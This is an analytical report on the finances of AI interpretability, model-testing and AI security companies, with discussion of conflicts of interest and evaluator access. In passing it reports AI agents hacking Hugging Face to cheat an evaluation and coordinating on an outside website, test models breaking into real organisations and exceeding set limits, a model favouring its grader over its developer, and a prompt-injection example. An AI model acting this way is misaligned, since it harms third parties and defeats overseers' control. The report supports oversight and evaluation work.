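Scientific discovery is one kind of contract work. A customer has a model that predicts well from biological data and wants to know what the model has learned that scientists have not. Prima Mente, a health care startup and one of Goodfire's first customers, had a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Goodfire found the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which the scientific literature had not linked to diagnosis. Such a finding is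 useful to science immediately, but it earns money only if it leads to a test or drug that works in patients, which can take years.

The table shows how much Goodfire would have to sell to be worth a given amount at ten times revenue, if all its revenue came from one product. The middle row uses its February valuation.

| Company value | Yearly sales needed | Silico users | Or $1 million contracts |
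|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $50 million | about 4,200 | 50 |
| $1.25 billion | $125 million | about 10,400 | 125 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | about 41,700 | 500 |

Ten thousand users is a lot for a tool that only people who train or modify AI models need. Investors might accept a higher multiple if sales were growing fast. At 40 times revenue, about 2,600 users would be enough, but few companies would keep that multiple in a contraction.

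### Goodfire's investors and customers

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in San Francisco in 2024. It is a public benefit corporation, like Apollo Research. Menlo Ventures led its $50 million Series A less than a year after its founding, and Anthropic also invested. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called interpretability research "among the best bets" for making AI models understandable.

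B Capital led Goodfire's $150 million Series B in February 2026. Five of the firms that joined the round had also invested in the Series A, which is encouraging because existing backers are the most likely source of money in a contraction. The share marketplace Forge puts Goodfire's total funding at $209 million and lists its $1.25 billion valuation as post-money, so the Series B investors bought 12% of the company.

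Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, as partners, though partners do not always pay. Its work with the Arc Institute concerns Evo 2, the institute's AI model of DNA. With the Mayo Clinic, Goodfire is trying to find out what genomics models have learned about disease. Partners at the investment firm DFJ Growth also mention model tuning in financial services (Glein, Tu and Sirenko), but they are explaining why their firm bought shares in Goodfire.

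The clearest example from ordinary business is Rakuten, the Japanese online shopping and finance company, which needs to detect personal data in several languages. In a talk, Mark Bissell of Goodfire used this example to contrast working directly on a model with the more expensive method of having a second AI model check every output (AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*).

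| Customer or partner | Goodfire's work | Main source of the customer's money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | AI sales and investors |
| Prima Mente | Explaining a model that detects Alzheimer's | Investors |
| Arc Institute | Studying a DNA model | Donors |
| Mayo Clinic | Studying genomics models | Patient care, grants and donations |
| Rakuten | Detecting personal data | Shopping, finance and telecoms |

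Goodfire therefore has more varied customers than a company that only tests models for AI labs. But without revenue figures, outsiders cannot tell what share of its sales comes from Rakuten and the hospitals.

### The talks with OpenAI

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. As OpenAI staff tried to understand this and other breaches, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about buying the company or partnering with it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire (The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*).

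Goodfire reportedly turned down the purchase because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, repeats this explanation and leaves readers to judge the motive. "More valuable" could mean more useful to AI safety, worth more money, or both.

The two companies settled on a smaller arrangement. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and the research group Transluce would place assessors inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the findings, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo's role is closer to an auditor's, since it will publish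 two reports and OpenAI cannot have a finding removed just because it is unfavourable.

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but several safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls well short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These limits matter less to Goodfire, which mostly needs the models and their training records, than to an auditor looking for things OpenAI would rather hide.

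The arrangement also puts Goodfire in an awkward position, because it is working on sensitive training runs at OpenAI while OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, owns some of Goodfire's shares. OpenAI's rules for assessors include a secure on-site environment and the disclosure of conflicts of interest, which should help. Other developers may still hesitate to show their unreleased models to a supplier with ties to two of their competitors.

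### Is the science ready to sell?

Much interpretability research since about 2020 has tried to solve the problem that many neurons (the individual units of a neural network) seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If that is right, researchers can't interpret the neurons directly and first have to train a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

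In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread their evidence. The cat-and-car neuron turned out to respond to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were when he used later improvements in network design, without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata also thinks people can now understand most neurons in language models with trillions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

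Some researchers were delighted with the paper, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model.

The numbers behind the claim are also in dispute. In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published a companion paper on an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some groups of its neurons for each word. They kept the most active 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups, about 8%, and switched off the rest. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If the model can predict nearly as well with so few neurons, explaining an output looks manageable.

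inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word rose about twentyfold. Even the lower share is nearly three times Goodfire's figure, although Gemma and Qwen models differ in design. Larger models therefore seem to be tidier in proportion but more work to explain, and the most powerful commercial models are probably larger still.

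Shone and Dunlap (2026) provided independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They found that neurons were better at detecting harmful text than keyword search but usually worse than detectors trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped auditors find hidden behaviour. However, these results come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether Goodfire's methods work on private designs, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. Goodfire could test this through its agreement with OpenAI.

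An interpretability company could have a healthy business even if Hilton's figure is right. To catch personal data, Rakuten needs a detector that is accurate enough and cheaper than the alternative, not an understanding of the whole model, and the science seems ready for jobs like that now. A developer that wants assurance that its model is not secretly planning something needs far more, because a probe that finds nothing may be targeting the wrong signal. The safety case for interpretability depends mostly on this second kind of use, so early sales could come from work that does little to advance it.

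If Cammarata is right, that could also hurt Goodfire, because customers could study the neurons directly with ordinary software and would have less need for specialists in untangling networks. Goodfire would then have to compete on the quality of Silico and the speed of its researchers, which are harder advantages to protect than a rare scientific skill.

### Will developers do the work themselves?

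The largest AI developers can hire their own interpretability researchers, and Anthropic has a well-known team. Shone and Dunlap's study is free for anyone to use. OpenAI did want outside help, but it first considered buying the supplier. That suggests large developers want to own their interpretability work, at least when they can afford it.

AI developers still have reasons to pay outside specialists, who can start immediately and have seen problems in many companies' models. They can also save developers a lot of money. Suppose a training run costs $200 million, and outside monitoring has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would waste a quarter of that. The expected saving is $2.5 million, so a $2 million contract is worth buying. In a contraction, the developer might run an $80 million job instead. The expected saving would then fall to $1 million, and the same contract would no longer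 be worth buying.

Smaller companies that build models for medicine or robotics are more natural customers because few can afford an interpretability team. But many, including Prima Mente, depend on venture funding, so a contraction would reduce their budgets and Goodfire's funding at about the same time. Hospitals and research centres would be steadier customers, though they spend less and take longer to sign contracts.

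### Selling to ordinary businesses

Resect AI, which reportedly raised $25 million in September 2026, is instead aiming to sell to ordinary businesses. These businesses far outnumber the companies training large models, and their budgets depend much less on the AI boom.

The main obstacle is that probes and steering need access to a model's activations, and a business that uses Claude or ChatGPT over the internet gets only the text. An interpretability company can therefore sell its full service only to businesses that run open models themselves, unless the big developers agree to give it access to theirs. A contraction might help if it pushes businesses towards cheaper open models, but those businesses would also be looking for costs to cut. Most of them want to know whether the AI will leak data or give customers wrong answers, and software that monitors inputs and outputs, like Zenity's,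 addresses part of that without access to the activations.

A smaller company needs less revenue to justify its valuation. If Resect spent $1 million a month more than it earned, its $25 million would last just over two years. At ten times revenue, it would need $12.5 million in yearly sales to be worth $125 million, a tenth of the sales Goodfire would need to justify its last valuation.

### What Goodfire's price would mean in a down round

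Goodfire does not publish its spending either. If it had $180 million after the Series B and a net burn of $4 million a month, its money would last until November 2029. At $8 million a month, which is plausible if it hires quickly and rents a lot of computing power, it would run out in December 2027. It would have to look for investors around the middle of that year, when a contraction might be under way.

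If it needed $100 million and investors still accepted $1.25 billion as the pre-money valuation, it would sell 7.4% of the company. At $500 million, it would sell 16.7%. Venture contracts also usually contain an anti-dilution clause, which gives earlier investors extra shares when a later round is cheaper. The common version adjusts the price at which their preferred shares turn into ordinary ones:

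new price = old price × (existing shares + shares the new money would have bought at the old price) / (existing shares + shares actually sold)

Suppose Goodfire has 125 million shares, 15 million of which the Series B investors bought at $10 each. A new round values the company at $500 million before the new money, or $4 a share, and the company sells 25 million new shares. At $10, the same money would have bought only 10 million. The Series B conversion price therefore falls to $10 × (125 + 10) / (125 + 25), or $9, and the investors' $150 million converts into 16.7 million shares instead of 15 million. The extra shares are about 1% of the company, and much of that dilution falls on the founders and staff, though they lose far more from the drop in the share price.

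A sale would hurt them more. With an ordinary liquidation preference, the Series B investors would take back their $150 million if Goodfire sold for less than $1.25 billion. In a $500 million sale, the other shareholders would receive $350 million, compared with $440 million if the proceeds were split in proportion to ownership. At OpenAI's reported $5 billion, the other shareholders would have received about $4.4 billion, and the Series B investors would have turned $150 million into $600 million in about nine months.

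Turning down that much money puts pressure on Goodfire to justify the refusal. Staff who know the figure may find a later down round harder to accept, and Goodfire's researchers could easily get jobs at the big AI developers while they are still hiring. If Goodfire had to sell during a contraction, OpenAI would be an obvious buyer, and it would already know the researchers and how useful their work had been.

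## Can testing companies live on fees from a few large AI developers?

A small testing company can probably live on fees from a few large AI developers, but one that has raised tens of millions of dollars from venture investors probably can't, because developers seem unlikely to spend enough on outside testing to justify its valuation. Alice, Irregular, Gray Swan and Apollo Research all test models for leading developers, and all four also sell to ordinary businesses or plan to.

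### What a developer buys

Before releasing a model, a developer gives the testing company early access, often to a version with some safeguards switched off so that the testers can measure what the model can do. The developer's staff then weigh the testers' report alongside their own tests when deciding whether to release the model, delay it or add protections.

The companies specialise in different risks. Irregular mostly measures whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. Apollo looks for misbehaviour such as deception and sabotage. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared the model with recent OpenAI models and unfinished versions of Sol, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Alice and Gray Swan attack a model's defences to see whether users could get it to do something its developer forbids.

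Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running at least thousands of simulations on a new model and an older one for comparison, usually within 48 to 72 hours. A tester can work that fast only if it has built its tests beforehand, so it has to pay specialists between orders as well as during them.

Developers see outside testing as a supplement to their own. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report by an industry body of leading AI developers, says that internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and that outsiders can confirm the results, add an independent method or supply missing expertise "where appropriate". A developer short of money could easily decide to do without outside testing.

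### Four testers and their customers

Alice is the largest of the four. It began in 2018 as ActiveFence, which tracked fraud rings and extremist networks for consumer platforms, and it now uses its archive of harmful material to test AI models. Its customers have included Amazon and TikTok as well as AI developers, according to TechIntelPro's *Alice Emerges as Safety Layer for AI and Social Platforms* (2026). Businesses also pay Alice to check the AI they already use for data leaks and violations of company rules.

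In August 2026 Alice raised $140 million in a round led by Apax Digital, bringing its total funding to $280 million. The announcement gave no valuation, but Alice's chief executive told Bloomberg it was close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers reported $700 million to $800 million (Dina 2026, in *Schwartz*). Alice puts its annual recurring revenue at nearly $100 million, so investors valued it at seven to ten times revenue. That multiple is modest for an AI company and leaves Alice less exposed than most to a fall in valuations.

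Built In Boston's *Alice (Formerly ActiveFence)* lists 413 employees. If each costs $200,000 a year, the staff cost about $83 million, and Alice may be close to covering its costs. Outsiders can't tell how much of its revenue comes from AI developers. Coverager's *Alice raises $140M for AI safety and security* reports that Alice's AI business grew by more than 500% in two years, but that could mean growth from $5 million to $30 million, with another $70 million coming from elsewhere.

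Irregular, founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, depends much more on the developers. Sequoia invested $30 million, and a second round of about $50 million followed a few weeks later, CTech reported. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) cites a source who said the deal valued the company at $450 million. Its yearly revenue was then in the "millions". A year later, Irregular was in talks to raise more than $100 million from Thrive Capital and Greenoaks, according to CTech. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) put the valuation at $1.5 billion. The round was not final on 23 September.

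Fees from AI developers could hardly support a $1.5 billion valuation for Irregular. If eight developers each spent $10 million a year on outside testing, the whole market would be $80 million. At 40 times revenue, Irregular would need $37.5 million in yearly sales to be worth $1.5 billion, or nearly half of that market. At ten times revenue, it would need $150 million, almost twice the market. A 30-person firm that costs $10 million a year to run could live on an eighth of the market, but venture investors would have little reason to back it. Irregular's founders are aiming at a larger market. CTech's *We’re aiming to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that they want to match those two giant security companies, which sell mainly to ordinary businesses and governments.

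Gray Swan, which grew out of AI safety research at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a $40 million Series A in May 2026, co-led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona (Link 2026, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*). Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Eleven recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, name Gray Swan as a security evaluator (RegTech Analyst, *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*). The company plans to spend some of the new money on selling to businesses.

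Apollo Research started in 2023 on charitable money, including a start-up grant from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. When it became a public benefit corporation, it raised a seed round led by the venture firm 50Y. Apollo Research named the investors but did not say how much it raised. The investors were willing to put in more than it accepted.

Apollo has since made evaluations of current models its second priority, behind research into how scheming arises, because it thinks tests of today's models can't predict how the next generation will behave (Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026)). Its product, Watcher, lets a company's security staff set limits on AI coding agents and blocks actions that break them. Apollo says that by December Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) a month for software companies and multinationals. That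 suggests real use, though the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much the customers pay.

| Company | Legal form | Funding | Known customers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | For-profit company | $280 million in total | Anthropic, Google, Cohere, Amazon, TikTok | Nearly $100 million ARR |
| Irregular | For-profit company | $80 million, with more than $100 million under discussion | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, UK government | "Millions" in 2025 |
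| Gray Swan | For-profit company | $40 million Series A | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Not public |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Seed round of unpublished size, plus grants | OpenAI, users of coding agents | Not public |

### When several customers cut back at once

A hypothetical testing company with $20 million in yearly revenue, $30 million in yearly costs and $40 million in the bank loses $10 million a year, so its runway is 48 months. Three developers supply 70% of its revenue. If each cuts its order by half, revenue falls by 35% to $13 million, the yearly loss rises to $17 million and the runway drops to 28 months. To get back to 48 months, the company would have to cut its yearly costs by $7 million, nearly a quarter.

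The damage depends on how much of the revenue comes from those three customers:

| Share of revenue from the three developers | Fall in revenue if each halves its order | Runway afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 28 months |
| 40% | 20% | 34 months |
| 20% | 10% | 40 months |

Having three customers instead of one helps only if they decide for different reasons. If each had a 20% chance of halving its order in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three reacted to the same fall in AI investment, the chance could be as high as 20%.

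A developer that tests each model as carefully as before will still spend less on testing if it releases fewer models. A developer that pays $500,000 for tests of each new model and releases eight models a year spends $4 million. If it runs short of money for training and releases only four, it spends $2 million.

In 2026 Irregular's customers ran into trouble at the same time for another reason. In May, models from four of them got into the systems of real organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Irregular had told the models that they were in a simulation, but it had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, and a made-up company in one test shared its name with a real website. Anthropic found three cases when it reviewed its test records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It went public on 30 July, OpenAI and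 Meta followed in August, and Google confirmed its own cases only in mid-September. Constantin (2026) argued in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the episode was mainly a failure to manage a supplier, and that separate announcements had made it look like four developers losing control of their models.

OpenAI (2026) announced that its partnership with Irregular would continue after the mistake. If OpenAI had ended it, Irregular might have lost most of its revenue in a month. A few weeks later, investors were discussing a valuation of Irregular more than three times the previous one. Developers may have few other suppliers able to do the work. But money for AI was also plentiful then, and a developer looking for savings could have used the same mistake as a reason to end the contract.

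### Why a developer might cut outside testing, and why it might not

A large AI developer would save little by ending outside testing. If Anthropic spent $50 million a year on it, that would be less than 0.1% of the $69.8 billion it owes for computing in the 12 months after September 2026. But companies rarely decide cuts by looking at their total spending, and a safety team that has to reduce its budget by a fifth will probably drop a contractor before it dismisses a colleague. The fees are also a larger share of a smaller developer's budget.

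In-house teams are a bigger threat, because they know the model better and can start work earlier. Automated tests make it easier for them to do without outside testers. Haize Labs, a New York startup, sells software for automated red teaming, and a developer can have its own models write attacks. This could push down the price of routine testing even if demand holds up. Some of the work still requires people. Fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations went wrong, usually hundreds of steps in, but these failures were hard for ordinary monitoring software to detect because the records of any cyberattack test are full of suspicious activity. Irregular has responded by expanding its manual review.

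Developers can also get some outside testing without paying, from METR and from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government. A developer that wanted to keep reporting outside tests in its system cards could rely on those two and drop a paid tester. But neither can test everything, and during the institute's tests in July, models went beyond the limits it had set.

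The incidents of 2026 are the best reason to expect developers to keep paying for testing. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). The chief executives of both companies had called for AI development to slow down (NPR (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic adopted the idea without waiting for its rivals (Mills (2026), in *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach*). Cancelling testing contracts soon after that would look bad, but this pressure could fade if a year or two passed without another serious incident.

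Some of the incidents happened during outside tests, which could have turned developers against testers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests until it can contain them better. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called such controls "basic". Better containment will cost testers money, and small ones may struggle to afford it.

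Customers are another source of pressure on developers. ComplexDiscovery, a publication for legal and security professionals, advised its readers to ask which outside evaluators test a model before buying it. Buyers may ignore this advice. It would matter more if banks or hospitals wrote the question into their purchasing rules, because a developer without a good answer would then lose sales.

Naming Gray Swan or Apollo in one system card makes it awkward for a developer to leave them out of the next, and OpenAI has publicly committed to hosting outside assessors. But such promises are voluntary, and Anthropic has already withdrawn a much more important one, its commitment to pause. Legal duties to commission outside audits would be harder to drop, but the main American one does not start until 2028.

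Even during the boom, developers sometimes released models before outside testing was complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI had not been able to check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards when OpenAI released the model in April 2026. OpenAI relied on its own tests instead. A tester has little power to raise its prices if a developer can launch without waiting for it.

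### Can a paid tester report bad news?

A developer usually wants to know about faults in its models, as long as it is told privately and early enough to act. It pays companies like Alice or Gray Swan to find them, and a tester that never found any would soon look like a waste of money. Conflict starts when a finding would delay a release or the tester wants to publish it.

Outsiders rarely see how testers handle that conflict. Alice's chief executive declined to tell Bloomberg which models his company had tested, citing confidentiality. Irregular notified the organisations its tests had harmed, but published its own account only after all the affected customers had made their statements, saying it did so out of respect for their processes. This may have been ordinary courtesy between business partners, but it meant the public did not learn what the four cases had in common until September,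 although Irregular had known since July.

Testing companies that depend on a few developers take a greater risk in publishing harsh findings when investors are scarce. A tester with $12 million in cash that loses $500,000 a month has 24 months of runway. If a developer that pays it $6 million a year leaves after a harsh public report, the monthly loss doubles and the runway falls to 12 months. In a good market, that is enough time to find another investor or customer. If the tester had only $4 million left, losing that developer would cut its runway from eight months to four, and it might close. Its managers could judge the model the same way in both cases but soften the report's wording in the second.

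Testers do have a reason to protect their reputation by being strict, because one that passes a dangerous model and is later found out could lose every customer at once. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen did not survive its part in the Enron scandal. It had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. That is an uncomfortable parallel for a company like Apollo, which evaluates developers' models and also sells a monitoring product to firms that build AI agents. A company with four months of cash also has less reason to care about its reputation in five years.

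Removing the fee solves only part of the problem, because the developer also controls access. METR is unpaid, but it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post (METR, 2026). When METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

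The limits on the investigation mattered. US Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman in September that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any information. Although their work was narrow, METR and Redwood still published a 91-page account of agents coordinating an attack on another company, which was unflattering to OpenAI. Unlike a company with three customers, an unpaid investigator can also walk away from bad terms without losing income.

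### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedies are rules that testers set for themselves. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks developers for market-rate fees but refuses work where payment depends on the result. It takes no grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a developer do not work on evaluations of its models. Anthropic is a shareholder in Goodfire, so Goodfire would break the investment rule if it evaluated Anthropic's models.

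These rules cover bribes and shareholdings, but not the hope of repeat business or investors who own shares in both a testing company and its customer. Thrive Capital, one of the firms in talks with Irregular, is a major investor in OpenAI, an Irregular customer. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and went on to chair its safety committee. Neither connection shows that anyone changed a finding, but readers of a test report should know about them. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, argues for disclosing who the auditors are and warns that developers have strong reasons to influence what audits report.

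The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, goes further by refusing cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of their models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Brundage has suggested two ways to pay for audits on a larger scale. Developers could pay into a common fund, or pay for their own audits without choosing the auditor.

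In its simplest form, the fund might collect $5 million a year from each of six developers, and an independent board would divide the $30 million among testers. A developer unhappy with a report could complain to the board but could not cancel the contract. The testers would still depend on the same industry, so if three developers halved their payments in a contraction, the fund would shrink by a quarter. Contributions agreed several years in advance would reduce this risk. The board would also need power over access, because a tester given only a week of data can't learn much, even with secure funding.

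AVERI has tested a technical fix for part of the access problem. Testers normally have to send their questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them and train its next model to do well on them. Developers don't want to hand over their models either. In a pilot with Google, both sides approved the code in advance, then sent an encrypted model and encrypted questions to a sealed part of a computer that neither could look inside. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers and grade them. The pilot used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI gave Google its results in confidence. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it couldn't inspect some of Google's code and Google's own services helped confirm that the computer was secure.

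The computing overhead was less than 5%, but the legal agreements and code review took far more effort. A new testing company would struggle to pay for that work with every customer, so a shared arrangement would suit it better than separate negotiations.

Apollo wants testers to start during training, because a model may learn to scheme and then learn to hide it before outsiders see the finished version. It has some evidence that unfinished versions can differ greatly. In one scenario that involved breaking a promise, a late version of an OpenAI model favoured what its grader would reward over what its developer wanted 87% of the time, while an earlier version did so 40% of the time. Training-run assessments would examine unfinished versions, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs. They could run alongside training without delaying a release, and one specialist team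 could serve several developers.

Apollo doubts that developers will buy these assessments as help with debugging. Developers' own engineers are better placed to fix the faults they already care about, and they have the least reason to investigate the faults that most need an outsider. Since September, Apollo has argued for evaluators who work inside the developer with the same access as employees. It says tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident (Apollo Research). OpenAI's programme is a limited step in that direction. A long placement might also bring in steadier income than a test before each release, but it ties up researchers with one customer. A tester that has moved its best people into OpenAI's offices would find it harder to replace that income if OpenAI ended the arrangement.

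## Do AI security startups survive on sales or by being bought?

Larger companies have bought many of the startups that made the first AI filters and scanners for ordinary businesses, usually for five to fifteen times what investors had put in. The main independent companies have raised much more and are growing fast, but only Zenity gives even a rough revenue figure. These companies depend more on sales than the earlier startups did, because a takeover at a typical price would leave less for their founders and staff.

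### What ordinary businesses buy

A business that uses an AI model usually didn't train it and can't repair it, but it can control the model's inputs and outputs and what the model may do inside the company's systems.

Filters check the messages going into and out of a model. They mainly target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an email might contain an instruction in white letters for an assistant to forward the whole inbox. Lakera, a Swiss startup, and CalypsoAI both sold these filters.

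Suppose an assistant receives a million messages a month, 100 of them attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks one in 200 honest messages would stop 95 attacks and about 5,000 honest messages. Only about one in 54 blocked messages would be a real attack. Making the filter less sensitive would block fewer honest messages but let more attacks through. Even with a 5% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

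Filters help with misuse of AI, but they do much less about a model that pursues the wrong goal, because its messages may look normal.

Scanners inspect a model or an application before a business relies on it. The files of a freely available model can contain hidden code that runs when someone opens them. HiddenLayer, a Texas company, checks models and the software packages they depend on for tampering, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). The company also attacks models to find weaknesses and monitors them once they are in use. Promptfoo's tool runs a developer's list of test cases against an AI application and reports which ones fail. This is a cheaper kind of testing than AI developers buy from companies like Irregular. It finds known weaknesses in one application, and a clean result is little evidence of how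 the underlying model would behave elsewhere.

A third group of tools tracks how staff use AI. Most corporate employees in America have probably signed up for ChatGPT, and their security teams either don't know or can't keep up, according to Fortune (2026). Prompt Security's software monitors this use, partly to stop people from pasting company secrets into outside services. Dante Security, a newer company, links the actions of AI agents to the employees responsible for them. *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents* (Orbach, 2026) reported this on the day that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price. These tools mostly protect data, but a company also has to know which agents it has before it can restrict them.

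Zenity's check on whether agents are keeping to their purpose comes closest to what safety researchers mean by preventing harmful AI behaviour. The check happens before each action, according to CTech's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C*, and could work whether the agent had been tricked, misread its instructions or adopted a goal of its own. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that one of the summer's runaway agents had escaped because nobody had properly restricted its access. But a capable agent that disguised a harmful action as a routine one would be much harder to catch than a clumsy one.

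Governance software, such as Credo AI's, records which AI systems a business uses, which risks the business has assessed and which rules apply. It affects safety indirectly. Good records can lead a manager to stop a bad project, but a business can also fill in every form without changing what it does.

### Fast growth from an unknown starting point

| Company | Latest known round | Total raised | What it says about sales |
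|---|---|---|---|
| Noma Security | $100 million Series B, July 2025 | $132 million | ARR up more than 1,300% in a year |
| HiddenLayer | $100 million Series B, September 2026 | More than $155 million | ARR up more than tenfold in a year |
| Zenity | $125 million Series C, August 2026 | About $185 million | "Tens of millions" a year, tripled in each of the past two years |
| Credo AI | $21 million, 2024 | About $40 million | Revenue tripled, in a 2024 statement |

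Noma, an Israeli company that protects AI applications and agents, raised its Series B at a valuation of $400 million, according to unnamed sources in Globes' *AI and agent security co Noma raises $100m*. *Noma Security Raises $100M to Drive Adoption of AI Agent Security* (Seals, 2025) reported that it had dozens of customers. A 1,300% rise in annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a fourteenfold increase. If Noma's ARR rose from $0.5 million to $7 million, investors paid 57 times ARR; if it rose from $2 million to $28 million, they paid 14 times. Noma did not disclose its revenue, but CTech put its staff at 40, which fits $7 million better than $28 million.

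The same question applies to HiddenLayer's growth. If its ARR is now $20 million, it was below $2 million a year earlier, when the company was three years old. HiddenLayer (2026) names no customers, but it lists more than 50 new ones by industry, including banks, insurers, drug companies, airlines and American defence and intelligence agencies. A fall in AI investment would barely affect most of those customers' budgets. The company also helps protect a service with more than 700 million weekly users for an AI developer, which is presumably more exposed. SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* gives the total raised.

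By a rough estimate, the money Zenity raised in August would last 37 months, to September 2029. The company has more than 230 employees, who would cost $46 million a year at $200,000 each. If other costs bring the total to $60 million and revenue is $30 million, of which $22.5 million is gross profit, Zenity loses $37.5 million a year. About $10 million of the August round went to employees and founders who sold some of their shares, which left roughly $115 million for the company. If revenue halved, that would last 28 months.

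Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, expects revenue to triple again in 2026. That would bring it to $90 million, and the gross profit of $67.5 million would cover the assumed costs if Zenity stopped hiring. Zenity doesn't plan to stop, because it is using the new money to expand in Europe and Asia, but it could if it were no longer able to raise money from investors. Few of the companies in the earlier chapters could cover their costs by stopping hiring.

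Credo AI is much smaller and harder to judge. In July 2024 it announced that it had tripled its revenue that year, but GetLatka's *Credo AI revenue & funding* (2026) estimates that revenue rose only from $3.2 million in December 2023 to $3.7 million in October 2024. Neither source is strong, because Credo AI gave no starting figure and GetLatka's funding total of $18.3 million seems to omit the $21 million round. Adding that round gives $39.3 million, which is one of two totals on the job site Simplify's *Credo AI* page. The other is $41.3 million.

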